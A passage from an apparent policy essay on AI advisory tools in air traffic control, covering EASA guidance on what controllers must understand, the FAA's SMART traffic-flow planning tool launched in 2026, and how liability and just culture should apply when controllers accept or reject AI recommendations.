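The first five rows describe what users need. Kirwan contrasts the last row with the explanations that crews need, so European thinking on this point is close to the view that controllers can leave the inner workings to engineers. Unlike the strictest version of that view, it includes reasons among the things controllers need.

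However, data sources are in the wrong place. The source of a tool's live data is often the most useful fact a controller can know about it, as it was in the Delft experiment with false positions. For training data, controllers could mostly manage with a statement of how those data limit the tool.

None of the wording sets a standard that a controller could pass or fail. One employer might decide that controllers "properly understand" a tool's limitations once they have signed for a two-page leaflet, while another might use a simulator to test whether they can predict its errors. The experiments on operators' knowledge suggest that the simulator test is much more useful, but this wording would permit either approach unless EASA specifies how to show compliance.

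### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched an AI planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), starting with the three major airports around Washington. NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) puts the project's cost at $875 million. The developer, Air Space Intelligence, previously made software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

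SMART combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). Traffic managers regulate how many aircraft head for an airport or a block of airspace, and controllers then separate the aircraft that arrive. FAA leaders told NPR that the software considers all planned airline flights along with weather, wind and other factors, and adjusts schedules to reduce congestion. The FAA's launch announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes the output as recommendations.

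SMART deals with traffic flow, while controllers remain responsible for separation. In *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promises a "slow roll into the airspace" for AI, which will at first supply information rather than make operational decisions. By choosing a planning tool, the government avoids the hardest questions about learned software, because people have hours to notice a poor recommendation about tomorrow's schedule.

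Traffic flow still affects separation indirectly, because it determines how many aircraft a controller has to separate. Suppose 42 aircraft are due at an airport in an hour when it can take 36, and traffic managers accept the software's recommendation to delay six of them. A thunderstorm arrives early and cuts the airport's capacity to 28. Controllers now have eight more aircraft in the air than the runway can take, and must slow them or put them in holding patterns. Controllers would benefit from knowing that the plan assumed the storm would come later, because they could prepare for the extra work before the eight aircraft reached them. They don't need to know how the software picked the six flights to delay.

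It isn't clear that anyone has arranged to tell controllers such things. Neither NPR's report nor Duffy's remarks describes any training for them. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), told NPR that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce. That falls well short of the National Research Council's 1998 advice to involve operators in choosing and testing new equipment. Even if traffic managers are the tool's users, controllers will receive the resulting traffic and are well placed to notice when it doesn't match the plan.

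Critics have focused on other matters. Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years as an FAA controller, expects SMART to be "another tool in the toolbox" and is not worried about safety, because people will still separate the aircraft. He doubts that it will do much about the shortage of thousands of controllers. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, found many experts sceptical about how the FAA was introducing SMART. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, also had doubts, but that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of them by early October.

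### Who answers for bad advice

If a future tool proposes an instruction that leads to a loss of separation, somebody will ask why the controller accepted it. In a paper for its annual conference, IFATCA (2025) asked what liability controllers will have when they are "recommended, or even compelled to obey the machine's orders". Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that respondents to an EASA survey also named liability among the risks, and that about two-thirds expressed reservations about AI.

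European aviation judges mistakes under a principle called just culture. The EU regulation on reporting incidents defines it as not punishing front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", while not tolerating gross negligence or deliberate violations. What controllers are taught about an AI tool therefore affects whether it is fair to punish them for a mistake, as well as how safely they work. If nobody taught them that a tool ignores storms, accepting its suggested turn into one may well be commensurate with their training. The same decision is harder to excuse if the course covered this limitation and the display showed the storm. Criminal courts follow national law, so just culture doesn't settle what they will do.

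There is a reasonable case for holding controllers responsible for the advice they accept. They can often check an instruction against the surrounding traffic, and they have the authority to refuse it. If they weren't responsible, a busy controller would have less reason to check.

This case depends on the controller being able to check the software's proposal. If a proposed descent leads through the altitude of an aircraft on the display, the controller has the information needed to reject it. But if the software and the display use the same false position, even a careful controller could not notice the error, and the only basis for blame would be that the controller was the last person involved in the decision.

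Controllers need time to check a tool's proposals as much as they need information about the tool. Suppose a proper check takes 40 seconds and the tool makes 60 proposals an hour. Checking them all would take 40 minutes of every hour. If managers have staffed the sector on the assumption that approvals take 15 minutes of each hour, they have in effect decided that controllers will approve most proposals without a proper check. Those managers should bear some of the responsibility if a controller approves a bad proposal. Courts can take a similar view of managers' decisions. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the company that ran the Zurich centre.

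Controllers also need protection when they reject a tool's advice. If managers question every refusal that turns out to have been unnecessary but never question an acceptance that caused no trouble, controllers will learn to accept. They would still formally make the final decision, but they would be, in IFATCA's terms, close to compelled. Employers could reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of acceptances as well as refusals, and by asking in each case what the controller could have known at the time.

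EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and advises authorities to ask who remains responsible under advanced automation. Its levels partly answer this, since the user is still mainly responsible at Level 2B, while the software has full authority at Level 3. Software can't lose a licence or pay damages, so responsibility there has to fall on the organisations that built, approved and operate it. The difficult cases will be at Level 2, where a controller can in principle override an action but may have had only a few seconds to notice it. IFATCA's proposal to share responsibility according to actual control and knowledge fits those cases best, but to apply it, investigators would need records of what the display showed and for how long.
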